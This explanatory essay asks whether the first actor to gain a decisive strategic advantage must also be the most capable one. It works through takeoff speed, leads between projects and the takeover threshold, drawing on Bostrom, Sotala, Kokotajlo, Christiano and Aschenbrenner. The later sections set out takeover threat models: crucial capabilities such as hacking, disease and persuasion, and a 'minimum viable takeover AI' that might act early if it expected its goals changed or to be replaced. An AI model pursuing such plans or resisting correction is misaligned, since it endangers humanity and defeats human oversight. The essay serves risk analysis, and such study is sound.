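# Whether decisive strategic advantage requires being the most capable actor

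## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and what counts as being most capable?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The actor that holds it may be a state, a company, a small group of people or an AI system. Bostrom was writing about machines far more intelligent than people, and most later writing on the idea also concerns AI, but the definition is not limited to AI. A monopoly on some weapon could in principle also give an actor a decisive strategic advantage.

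The idea has since moved from philosophy into politics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a belief that has taken hold in the United States that the country is already in a race with China, and quotes President Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Having the best AI might not be the same as coming out on top, although the slogan equates them. A country with the second-best AI could have far more computers to run it on, or could move sooner. Whether the first actor to gain a decisive strategic advantage must also be the most capable one depends partly on facts about AI and rivals' defences, and partly on what "decisive strategic advantage" and "most capable" mean.

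Bostrom linked a decisive strategic advantage to an older idea, the singleton. His note *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, internal or external, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nothing could thwart, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom grouped these under one name because they could all solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

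An actor with a decisive strategic advantage can use it to establish a singleton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the usual route, in which the holder stops all other AI programmes, by threat or military action, and so makes its dominance permanent. But a singleton could also grow out of agreement or shared values, without conquest, and an actor could have the advantage and never build a singleton.

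Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, lasting days or weeks, the first project would be far ahead of any rival, which is the main reason for expecting the leader in AI to win. A slow takeoff would last years, so several projects could go through it at the same time. An intelligence explosion is AI progress that speeds itself up because AI does the research. Pimpale's Substack essay series, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, recounts how the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. A machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and the cycle could continue until humans were far behind. Rendall and colleagues extend this loop to hardware, since AI could also improve chips and the factories that make them, and they think the work of AI coding agents is arguably an early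 stage of the loop.

### A threshold that moves

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage when it can dominate the world, and how much power that takes depends on what everyone else can do to stop it. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The takeover threshold is the least ability and resources with which an actor could dominate the world, given everyone else's defences at the time.

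Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) points out that how much skill in biowarfare an AI would need to be a major danger depends on how well the world can defend itself against biowarfare. Faster vaccine production would raise the threshold for an attacker who relied on disease. A government that neglected its computer networks would lower it for one who relied on hacking.

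AI progress also moves the threshold, because defenders use AI too. Oscar Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that supremacy depends on the size of the gap between rivals, and that there is no level of AI at which arriving a week early automatically brings it. If Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power, however good both become. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise a similar doubt in *Against racing to AGI*, where they number successive levels of AI 1, 2, 3 and so on. Advocates of racing seem to assume that an actor who reaches some level N gains a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, including a rival at level N − 1, but this is not obvious. If a decisive advantage takes a lead of several levels, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard it as an open question whether anyone can get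 that far ahead.

Two actors can also face different thresholds, because each has to overcome everyone else's defences but not its own. If B has spent heavily on protecting itself and A has not, A faces a higher threshold than B.

Domination requires more than the ability to cause destruction. The EA Forum entry suggests that it may require a position safe from future attacks as well as present ones. An actor far below the takeover threshold could still do terrible damage, so Sotala introduced a separate term, major strategic advantage, for advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here means serious harm on a global scale, with ten million deaths or more. Some people already have that much power. Sotala points out that whoever commands a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war with no more than human intelligence. Nobody can sensibly hold that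 only the most capable actor could cause a catastrophe, so the dispute is about whether only the most capable actor could achieve domination.

### Four meanings of "most capable"

In discussions of AI races, "the most capable actor" usually means the one whose AI performs best across the board. This definition leaves out a good deal.

An actor could instead be the best in the one domain that decides the contest. If that domain is breaking into computer networks, an AI that ranks third in general ability might still rank first where it matters. Sotala calls such abilities crucial capabilities, since an AI with only the ones needed for a takeover would be as dangerous as one that excelled at everything.

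"Most capable" could also mean having the most total power, counting AI, computers, money, territory, armed forces and allies together. Or it could mean being the most skilled at using what one has, as when a good general beats a larger army.

If "most capable" means having the most total power, then a decisive strategic advantage requires being the most capable actor by definition, because an actor that could dominate everyone else despite their resistance has more power than they do. We learn nothing about AI from this. The claim becomes informative only when power is measured independently, such as by chips, warheads or economic output, and then it can be false, since the side with more of these sometimes loses. People who say that the strongest always wins tend to switch between the two meanings, treating the claim about measured power as certain when only the claim about total power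 is true by definition.

Under the other three meanings, it is an open question whether a decisive strategic advantage requires being the most capable actor. An actor with the best AI may have too few computers to run it at scale. The best intruder may face a rival who is slightly less skilled but still good enough, and who has easier targets. A very skilful actor may have too few resources, while a clumsy one has so many that skill hardly matters.

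It also matters whose capability is being compared. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a set of reading notes on Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace points out that an AI's copies could together outdo the rest of humanity and still not give it a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties might control the copies and they might not act as one. A company might sell versions of its AI to many organisations, each with its own goals, and Grace thinks new technologies usually spread in this way. If every government can rent the best AI, none has a lead in AI that helps it dominate the others, and something else decides the contest between them.

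The same notes distinguish the people who build an AI from the people who control it. A laboratory with the best engineers might take orders from a ministry that understands very little of its work. If that ministry came to dominate the world, the state would have the advantage, though its own skill might be modest.

### Being able, being willing and succeeding

An actor may be able to dominate the world without wanting to. Bostrom's book separates the question of whether a project gets a decisive strategic advantage from whether it would use that advantage to form a singleton. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI would be more likely to form one than a human group. Even a group able to do it might hold back for many reasons, including moral scruples and the losses it might suffer in the attempt.

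Pimpale's Substack series says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when it has the "unilateral ability and plausible political will" to keep every other actor from developing stronger technology than its own, while its own development continues. Pimpale includes willingness because an option that an actor would never take, even in retaliation, can hardly count as an advantage. Pimpale's example is a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a select few who were immune. A terrorist group might find that acceptable and a democracy would not, so the weapon could give a decisive advantage to the group but not to the democracy.

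Pimpale also changes the goal from domination to halting rivals' technology, arguing that an actor who could impose a permanent halt during a slow takeoff would eventually dominate. This definition includes bloodless cases. For example, an enforceable treaty that set up a joint international AI project, with strong punishments for countries that defected, would give the advantage to the collective leadership of the countries in charge.

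Pimpale's argument has some merit, because willingness to bear losses does affect what an actor can achieve. The second essay in the series, Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, considers an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be launched. A few missiles would probably survive and be fired back, so what counts as success depends largely on whether the attacker could tolerate losing a city or two. An attacker prepared to lose two cities has a lower threshold for success than one prepared to lose none. Threats work in a similar way, since they influence only an opponent who believes them.

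But that second essay also assesses only technical feasibility, not political feasibility, which is roughly what Bostrom does. This makes sense because political will can change within days, after an election or an attack, while the ability takes years to build. Bostrom's definition seems better for working out who gains the advantage first. It allows for an actor that had the advantage and declined to use it. Under Pimpale's definition, an actor with no plausible will to use its power never had the advantage, so a less capable but more ruthless rival can be the first to gain one.

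Bostrom writes that if an AI already has a decisive strategic advantage, any attempt to stop it will fail, so a holder who tries will succeed. Delaney takes the term to mean a negligible chance of failure against any adversary, and uses "overwhelming strategic advantage" when the holder could also win with negligible losses. The United States, for example, might be sure of prevailing over China but lack an overwhelming advantage because it could lose trade or a city.

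An actor that comes to dominate the world did not necessarily have a decisive strategic advantage beforehand. An actor with a one-in-ten chance of success may try anyway and be lucky. Sotala describes AIs that would accept a low chance of success because waiting would lower it further. The first actor able to dominate, the first to try and the first to succeed could be three different actors.

### An example with numbers

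Suppose a single number could express how capable an actor's AI is, and that 80 is enough to dominate the world. In March, actor A is at 80 and gaining 5 points a month, while actor B is at 60 and gaining 20. If A did not act, B would reach 80 in April and lead A by 120 to 95 in June. But A acts in March and wins before B can catch up.

A had the best AI in March, so in one sense the most capable actor won. B had much better prospects, but A's victory ended the competition that B was about to win. A could win without being the best over the long run, as long as it was over the threshold when it acted and nobody could stop it.

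Suppose instead that B is at 100 in March, with the same rate of growth. B had already reached 80 in February, when A was at 75. B could have acted then but held back, perhaps to improve its odds or because its leaders didn't want to rule the world. In March A reaches 80, acts at once and takes B by surprise. This time the winner has the worse AI, by 20 points. A was the first to use a decisive strategic advantage, though B had gained one earlier.

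The case depends on the large assumption that B's extra 20 points do nothing for its defence. An actor can refuse to attack anyone and still guard itself closely. If B had used its better AI to do so, A's threshold in March might have been 95 instead of 80, in which case A would have attacked and lost.

If every actor faces the same threshold on the same capability scale, the first to cross it must be the most capable at that moment, because no one else has reached it yet. Luck aside, a less capable actor can dominate first only if a more capable one has passed up its chance or if their thresholds differ. For example, actor A might have a capability of 80 and need only 80, while actor B has 100 but needs 110. A's threshold could be lower because its AI excels in the domain that matters, because it has more machines or money, because it uses them better, or because its rivals are badly defended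 and it is not. When A dominates because its threshold is lower, it is the first to gain the advantage as well as the first to use it, even though its AI is less capable than B's.

### Can two actors hold the advantage at once?

When B holds back at 100 and A arrives at 80, both are over the threshold, so both may have a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues write that at most one party could win a race to superintelligence. They must be right if winning means domination, since two actors cannot each completely dominate a world that contains the other. It is less clear that only one actor can hold a decisive strategic advantage, because an advantage is an ability, and two runners can both be able to win a race that only one of them will win.

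At most one actor can have the ability to dominate the world if that ability is unconditional, meaning that the actor could do it whatever anyone else did, even if another actor struck first. If A and B both had this ability, both could exercise it, and each would end up ruling the other, which is impossible. This is the ordinary sense of the term, and it fits Bostrom's remark about resistance. If every attempt to stop the holder will fail, no one else can have the same advantage, because a second holder would be able to stop the first.

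Suppose instead that each could dominate only by moving first. Two countries might each have missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's on the ground, but no way to protect their own. Neither then has a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so whichever launches first wins. It would be strange to call either position a decisive advantage when the other side could win by launching first. Because the outcome depends on who launches first, B's 20-point lead in AI makes no difference unless it helps B see the attack coming or launch sooner.

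Sotala describes two AIs that could each gain a decisive strategic advantage by preparing for long enough. But the longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to act first. Each therefore has a reason to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is poor. Rendall and colleagues warn that worries about a first strike, justified or not, could similarly make states quick to attack in a crisis.

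In February, only B was over the threshold, and it had a decisive strategic advantage in the ordinary sense. B lost that advantage the day A reached 80, even though B's AI had kept improving four times as fast as A's. To keep the advantage without conquering anyone, B would have had to hold A below the threshold, either by slowing A's programme or by strengthening the defences that A had to beat.

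## Why would the leader in AI be expected to win?

Bostrom argues for the leader by comparing the lag between the leading project and the next one with the length of takeoff. According to Grace's summary of the chapter, Bostrom used historical examples to estimate that rival projects are usually a few months to a few years apart. Suppose the lag is six months. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader has a superintelligent AI for almost half a year before its rival has even a human-level one. If takeoff lasts five years, the two projects go through most of it together, and the rival has a very strong AI of its own by the time the leader finishes.

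The cases in between are less obvious. Bostrom argued that the leader could still end up far ahead if the rival's takeoff began before the leader's had ended, because progress might speed up during takeoff. For example, if the leader's AI becomes ten times more capable in the last month of takeoff, a rival one month behind has a tenth of the leader's ability on the day the leader finishes. Other things could widen or narrow the gap, such as how quickly ideas spread and whether governments seize the leader's gains.

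The leader also has to use its lead. In *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein account for the time the first AI needs to prepare and carry out an attack, A, and the time the second needs to prepare a defence, D. They define an attack as anything that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence ready. Suppose every takeoff takes the same time, T, and the second AI's takeoff starts after a lag, L. Measured from the start of the first AI's takeoff, the first AI can complete an attack at T + A, and the second is safe from L + T + D onwards. T cancels out, so the first AI wins if A is less than L + D.

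A long lag makes this condition easy to meet. If the model's units are taken as days, a single winner is almost certain when the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes 6 on average and a defence takes 3. If the lag averages 15 days and an attack takes 30, with the same defence time, the probability falls to about 0.3%. If attacks are quicker than defences, the condition can be met without any lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this may be true of hacking when neither side has invested much, since an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while the defender must already have found that same flaw.

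Takeoff time cancels out only because the model treats an AI as unable to defend itself until its takeoff is over. That is a fair simplification if takeoff lasts a week, but an AI four and a half years into a five-year takeoff could probably put up some defence. The length of takeoff therefore matters, because it determines how strong the runner-up is when it is attacked.

### A lead of months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this kind of argument to the United States and China in *The free world must prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He drew a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it won the ground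 war in 100 hours. It lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which is the technological gap between the US-led coalition and Iraq in the Gulf War. He therefore argues that a lead of one to three years could be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

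The essay also makes the stronger claim that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. The Gulf War comparison doesn't support this, because at ten times the usual pace, three months are worth only two and a half years, and armies regularly beat opponents whose equipment is two years newer. Aschenbrenner's reason is that a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI that is substantially superhuman. The first superintelligent systems might then be enough to win on their own, before anyone had deployed them widely, for instance by shutting down an enemy's forces through hacking. The claim therefore depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, and on whether an AI can do decisive harm without new factories and weapons.

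*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. This view has three main assumptions: that AI will take over AI research, after which any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow; that the leader will be able to turn its AI into weapons and defences that neutralise its opponents cheaply; and that the people who build the AI will stay in control of it.

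The paper documents the doctrine with statements from several prominent figures, including Aschenbrenner. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". An Anthropic pitch deck predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. In a paper on superintelligence strategy, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. These statements are good evidence that influential people hold the view but much weaker evidence that it is true, and a company raising money has an obvious reason to tell investors that the leaders will stay ahead.

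People reject the doctrine for different reasons. Those who expect AI to escape human control mostly agree with it about the speed of progress and the power of the resulting AI. They also expect the most capable actor to win, but they think that actor will be the AI system rather than the company or country that built it. Others expect AI to replace a great deal of human work without ever producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the rest. If they are right, the leader in AI gains profits and prestige, but its lead over other projects has little to do with who dominates the world.

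Aschenbrenner's essay also gives a reason the leader might not finish first. He thinks safety might require a pause of, say, six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, and he wants the United States to have a large enough lead to allow for one. A country with a two-year lead could pause that long and still be well ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind any rival that didn't pause.

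### Runners-up who can fight back

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that a single project would get far enough ahead. In a guest contribution to Grace's reading notes, he points out that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or wartime coalition. A small group with better technology does research more slowly than everyone else put together, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its size. It also has a strong incentive to sell its technology, which is worth more when more people use it.

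Christiano estimated that a small group with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. In the discussion, Christiano added that even then the group would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. One reader objected that a project could dominate without producing half of everything, perhaps by outmatching the armies of the northern hemisphere, which are a small part of the world economy, or by stealing what others produced. Christiano replied that a project relying on theft would have to be better at it than the rest of the world, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a rich company's assets than the company was to confiscate theirs.

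That calculation assumes that the team's share of the world's resources is a fair guide to its power. Christiano allowed for an exception if AI research suddenly turned out to be worth far more than anyone had thought, in which case a company's share could jump from 0.01% to 90%. He agreed with Bostrom that an actor whose AI improved extremely quickly would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if most of the world didn't see it coming. They disagree mainly about how likely this is.

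Christiano expects gradual progress because somebody can nearly always build a slightly worse version of a technology first. In a passage debated in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano argues that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would bring growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great, so the best AI would arrive in a world already full of very good AI. He counts a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

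In Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes, the researcher Issa Rice infers from this that runners-up with almost equally capable AI can resist domination fairly effectively and will soon reach the leader's current level. The leader will have advanced further by then, but a defender only has to make the attack fail, which doesn't require matching the attacker in everything. Rice thinks that even Christiano would expect the leader's AI to take over if it were dropped into a world with no other advanced AI.

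Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for fast takeoff, argues that "almost as good" technology need not be "almost as powerful". A precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane weren't slightly slower aeroplanes. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but it was of no practical use at that point. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but have never got 10% of the way to the Moon.

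Christiano had anticipated the example of chimpanzees. He argued that evolution was not selecting them for usefulness, whereas AI developers will try to make every version as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thinks this explains away the one clear case. The examples supporting Yudkowsky show that small technical differences can have enormous consequences, but not how often this happens, or that it would happen between two AI projects whose systems already do much of the world's work. The central disagreement is whether some late improvement in AI will be more like getting an aeroplane off the ground for the first time or like making an existing one faster.

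Bostrom and Christiano could both be right about different periods. Rice's notes describe a takeoff that is gradual until AI is somewhat below human level in general intelligence and then becomes very fast. In that case, there would be many strong AI projects for years, as Christiano describes, but the outcome of the fast period would still depend on how the lag between projects compared with the length of the takeoff, as Bostrom argues. A project's early lead would matter only if it was still ahead when the fast period began.

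### The Industrial Revolution at a hundred times the speed

Even if progress is gradual, one project might get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) adopted Christiano's description of the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster" and argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, would be able to dominate the world.

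The argument starts from military history. Kokotajlo claims that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Steamships with iron hulls made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Planes in a dogfight with aircraft from 30 years earlier would have to stop only when they ran out of ammunition. Kokotajlo also compares military strength using Elo ratings, which rank chess players. A 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time, and Kokotajlo puts the Germany of 1939 about 400 points above the entire world of 1910.

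If a 30-year lead was enough during the Industrial Revolution, the equivalent is three years when progress is ten times faster, and less than four months when it is a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo thought that technology projects often have leads of this size. A project might be a year ahead when progress began to accelerate, lose half of that lead to spies, leaks and sales, and still be six months ahead. Kokotajlo equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed they equal 5 to 50 years, which exceeds 30 years only towards the faster end of that range.

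The historical premise is weaker than it looks. Germany's army in 1939 depended on fuel, steel and munitions that the world of 1910 could not have supplied in the same quantity or quality, so its tanks might well have run out of fuel. The figure of 30 years also comes from great powers, which already had a sizeable share of the world's people and industry. A single company sent back 30 years would have much better technology than anyone else, but hardly any soldiers. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight the United States, because it might use AI to gain control of the American government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks.

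Kokotajlo also addressed a common objection, that no project could pull ahead of everyone unless it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined. He used a simple model in which many projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard each one. A project can use all the published ideas and its own hoard, but not anyone else's hoard. Suppose there are 1,000 published ideas, the leader has hoarded 100 and each of 20 rivals has hoarded 10. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and each rival only 1,010, so the leader is ahead of every rival even though the rivals have hoarded 200 ideas between them, twice as many as the leader.

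The leader's margin also grows over time, because it adds to its hoard of ideas slightly faster than any rival. The simple model leaves out that ideas help produce more ideas, which would make the margin grow faster still. The leader can lose its margin if rivals steal its ideas or if it needs to sell them to raise money. Kokotajlo expected neither theft nor the need to sell to speed up as much as AI research. Spies would still be human, and the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb, even with spies inside the American project. Investors had also let AI companies run for years without a profit.

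### Ideas and clock time

A few months later Kokotajlo found a mistake in the argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). One can measure a lead by how many more ideas the leader has or by how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. He had shown that the leader's margin in ideas would grow, and had wrongly inferred from this that its lead in years would last.

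Suppose two projects keep all their discoveries to themselves, and each doubles its stock of ideas every year. The leader has 200 ideas and the follower has 100. A year later they have 400 and 200, and a year after that 800 and 400. The leader's margin has grown from 100 ideas to 400, but the follower is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. The distance between the cars keeps growing, but the one that entered the ramp three seconds earlier is still three seconds ahead at the top.

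This is the best case for the leader, because real projects learn a great deal from published work. Kokotajlo supposed that the leader makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public sources. Because the project behind it benefits equally from those sources, the leader's lead in discoveries still grows a little, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

If the leader is 100 ideas ahead, a follower that gains 100 ideas a year is one year behind. A follower that gains 1,000 ideas a year is only about five weeks behind. The leader can therefore lose most of its lead in time when the follower speeds up, even if the leader has lost no secrets and made no mistakes.

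The 2019 argument depended on a lead of about three years lasting until progress was ten times faster. A three-year lead is 300 ideas when progress runs at 100 ideas a year, but 3,000 when it runs at 1,000 a year, so the leader has to increase its margin tenfold just to stay three years ahead. At the old pace, 3,000 ideas would have been a 30-year lead, and no great power got that far ahead of all the others during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo concluded that the original argument was wrong, and that a strong automatic force works against a decisive strategic advantage whenever many projects share in the progress.

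The correction also affects the dominance doctrine, whose supporters say that the gap between the leader and the rest can only grow once AI does the research. This may well be true of the gap in ideas or raw ability, but the lead measured in time stays the same at best if both sides improve in the same way and share nothing, and it shrinks if they both draw on public research. The leader needs another advantage to get further ahead in time, such as more computers or a way to slow its rivals down.

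One reader of the review asked whether an actor's ability to dominate might depend on its lead in ideas. Kokotajlo said that it might, and that he would like to see data on whether the lead needed, in years, had fallen as the number of new ideas per year rose. The suggestion seems right, since an army's advantage comes from having what its enemy lacks, however long the enemy would take to catch up. But it doesn't fix the original argument, because Kokotajlo had already assumed that the necessary lead shrinks from 30 years to three when progress becomes ten times faster. In the example, both leads equal 3,000 ideas, so the leader still has to extend its lead from 300 ideas to 3,000. Measuring the lead in ideas would support the argument better if a few hundred of the right ideas, all in a single field such as hacking, were enough.

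### What survives of the argument

Kokotajlo kept two of his original claims: that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage in a slow takeoff, and that leads of that length are reasonably common today. He also thought such an advantage was still possible if progress was unevenly spread. He guessed that it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

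He gave no calculation for the 30%, but one can test it with the same invented numbers. Suppose the leading company does 30% of the research, its strongest rival does 10%, both keep their results to themselves, and everyone can use the remaining 60%. The leader's advantage over its rival then grows by 20% of all new ideas. At ten times the old speed, or 1,000 new ideas a year, a lead of 300 would take more than 13 years to reach 3,000. At a hundred times the old speed, or 10,000 a year, it would take about 16 months. These figures ignore the way ideas help to produce more ideas, which would favour the leader, but his guess still looks much more plausible at the higher speed.

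The leader's advantage also depends on how quickly others can copy its technology. Kokotajlo returned to this in a 2025 exchange about Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay on whether the leading country in AI could come to dominate through economic growth alone. Kokotajlo argued that people copy technology at a human pace. If a country with superintelligent AI is progressing at 100 times the normal speed, a six-month lead is like a 50-year lead in military technology. Engineers elsewhere may need months or years to take apart its products and work out how to make them, and by then the products are obsolete.

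Davidson saw no reason why AI would speed up designing a technology from scratch more than copying it, since the copier starts with extra clues and can use AI as well. But Kokotajlo was imagining a leader with superintelligence and rivals with little more than human engineers, whereas Davidson assumed the rivals had good AI of their own. Kokotajlo agreed that if other countries had a comparable AI workforce, copying might speed up almost a hundredfold too.

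They then considered a rival whose AI was six months behind in a very fast intelligence explosion. Davidson estimated that the leader's advantage might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. He accepted that copying could well be too slow then, but pointed out that the rival would have almost equally good AI once the explosion petered out, and might catch up if factories and robots took many more years to build. Kokotajlo expected industrial growth to be too fast for the rival to catch up.

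The size of the gap between the leader and a follower determines both how much better the leader's technology is and how well the follower can copy it. A follower whose AI is nearly as good can copy quickly and stay close, but one that has fallen far enough behind can't use even what it sees of the leader's technology. A modest lead might shrink for years and then become permanent if progress suddenly sped up.

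### When the best AI does come first

The actor with the best AI is likely to be the first able to dominate if progress is fast compared with its lead, if it keeps a large share of its discoveries to itself, and if it doesn't give up its lead by pausing. Its rivals must also be unable to improve much faster than it does. Kokotajlo imagined Israel leading the United States in AI by six months with less than a tenth of the computing power, but he withdrew the example almost immediately because he thought the United States would soon catch up.

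A fast takeoff also makes it less important whether some actors need more capability than others to take over. Suppose the leader needs a capability of 110 to dominate, the follower needs only 80, and both improve by 10 points a day. The extra 30 points take the leader three days, so a leader who is two weeks ahead still reaches its threshold first.

If AI improves by 5 points a month, the extra 30 points take six months. A leader who is only two months ahead will be at 90 when the follower reaches 80, and the follower will be able to dominate the world with the second-best AI.

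## Can one narrow ability be enough?

An actor with the second-best AI could have the lower takeover threshold because its AI excels at the one thing that decides the contest. Sotala starts from the familiar argument that an AI could become superintelligent and then take over the world. The second step is true almost by assumption, since a superintelligence is supposed to be far better than people at everything, including whatever a takeover requires. But many of its skills, such as chess, poetry and tax law, probably don't matter for a takeover. An AI without those skills could still have all the crucial capabilities, and people watching for superintelligence might not notice it coming.

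Some critics object that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes little sense to fear a machine that is simply "more intelligent". Sotala replies that the AI needs to be ahead only in the dimensions that matter for takeover. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts part of this. He argues that whether Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, has general intelligence is a red herring, because AI can cause harm without it. But an AI needs much less capability to cause harm than to dominate.

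### Hacking, disease and persuasion

The three main candidates for crucial capabilities are cyberattack, biological attack and persuasion, which Sotala calls social manipulation. Sotala doesn't claim that this list is complete, and other crucial capabilities no doubt exist. A combination of moderate abilities might also be as dangerous as one extreme ability.

An AI that could break into most computer networks could steal money and secrets and shut down systems its opponents rely on. It might also gain computers to run on, so one successful attack could provide the means for the next. A slight improvement in hacking ability might let an AI keep this chain of attacks going, turning it from a nuisance into a danger to the whole world. Its power could therefore jump suddenly even when AI as a whole is improving gradually.

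A disease spreads without further effort from the attacker, so a biological attack could kill a great many people. But it is a poor way to control anyone, because the attacker can't direct the disease once it spreads and has to protect its own side from it. An AI wouldn't fall ill, but it would still depend on people to run power stations and make computer chips, at least until it had robots to do the work.

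Persuasion may be the most versatile of the three. An AI that could talk people into almost anything wouldn't need to be good at hacking or running an army, because it could recruit people who were. But those people would also hear from their colleagues, their governments and other AIs, and a plot that depends on thousands of recruits is hard to keep secret.

The takeover threshold depends on the world's defences, and those against hacking, disease and persuasion improve at different speeds. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days of learning about it, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop, produce and distribute. There is no obvious quick fix for people trusting the wrong adviser. An AI could therefore be over the threshold in hacking one month and under it the next, without any change in the AI.

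### Broad and tall advantages

An actor has a broad advantage if it is better than its rivals at many things, and a tall one if it is far better at one thing. A small project can get a tall advantage more easily than a broad one. Suppose the leading laboratory makes 1,000 discoveries a year, spread evenly over ten fields, and a smaller one makes 300, all in hacking. The smaller laboratory is well behind overall but makes three times as many discoveries about hacking as the leader.

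The example assumes that skill at hacking comes from research on hacking. If it comes mostly from making AI better in general, the leader will get it too, perhaps without trying.

A large advantage in one ability helps less if a takeover requires many different abilities. For example, a plan might have ten steps that must all succeed. A specialist AI that never fails at the five hacking steps but has a 50% chance at each of the others would complete the plan about 3% of the time. More hacking skill wouldn't help, because the specialist already succeeds at those steps. A generalist AI with an 80% chance at every step would succeed about 11% of the time.

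But the specialist can choose a plan that suits it. If it avoided two of the steps it was bad at, perhaps by stealing enough money to hire competent people for them, its chance would rise to 12.5%, slightly better than the generalist's. So whether one ability is enough depends largely on whether it can replace the others. Hacking and persuasion can do this to some extent, because they can bring in money and helpers. The ability to start an epidemic can be used to frighten people, but otherwise it can't replace much.

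### The weakest AI that could take over

Some writers on AI risk ask what the "minimum viable takeover AI", the least capable AI that could take over, would look like. They suspect it might be clearly below human level at many mental tasks and superhuman at many others, much as language models already are. It might also make some of the same odd mistakes as those models. Such an AI might act before it was ready, for instance if it expected its developers to change its goals or replace it.

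An AI that needed two rare abilities probably wouldn't acquire both at once. By the time it had the second, it would have more than enough of the first. Defenders are therefore unlikely to face an AI that is only just good enough at everything it needs, but they may well face one that is only just good enough at something. That would help them, because precautions that a superintelligence would see through might work against an AI with a weak spot.

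People on the other side of this debate think that subjugating humanity takes far more than human-level ability. They think the threshold for winning is much higher than the threshold for escaping human control and attacking. On this view, many AIs would pass the lower threshold without coming near the higher one. Their failures would alert people to the danger, and an AI that could win would face people who had already studied its predecessors.

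The main reason to expect a wide gap is that AI developers test and correct their systems in the fields where they want to use them, so an AI built to run a factory would not have its geopolitical mistakes corrected. There is also no training data for running a secret worldwide conspiracy, so an AI would have to improvise with large numbers of unpredictable people. AI became superhuman at Go within months because it could play against itself at great speed, but self-driving cars took much longer than expected because rare events on real roads are hard to practise for. If taking over the world is more like driving than like Go, the first attempts will probably contain serious mistakes.

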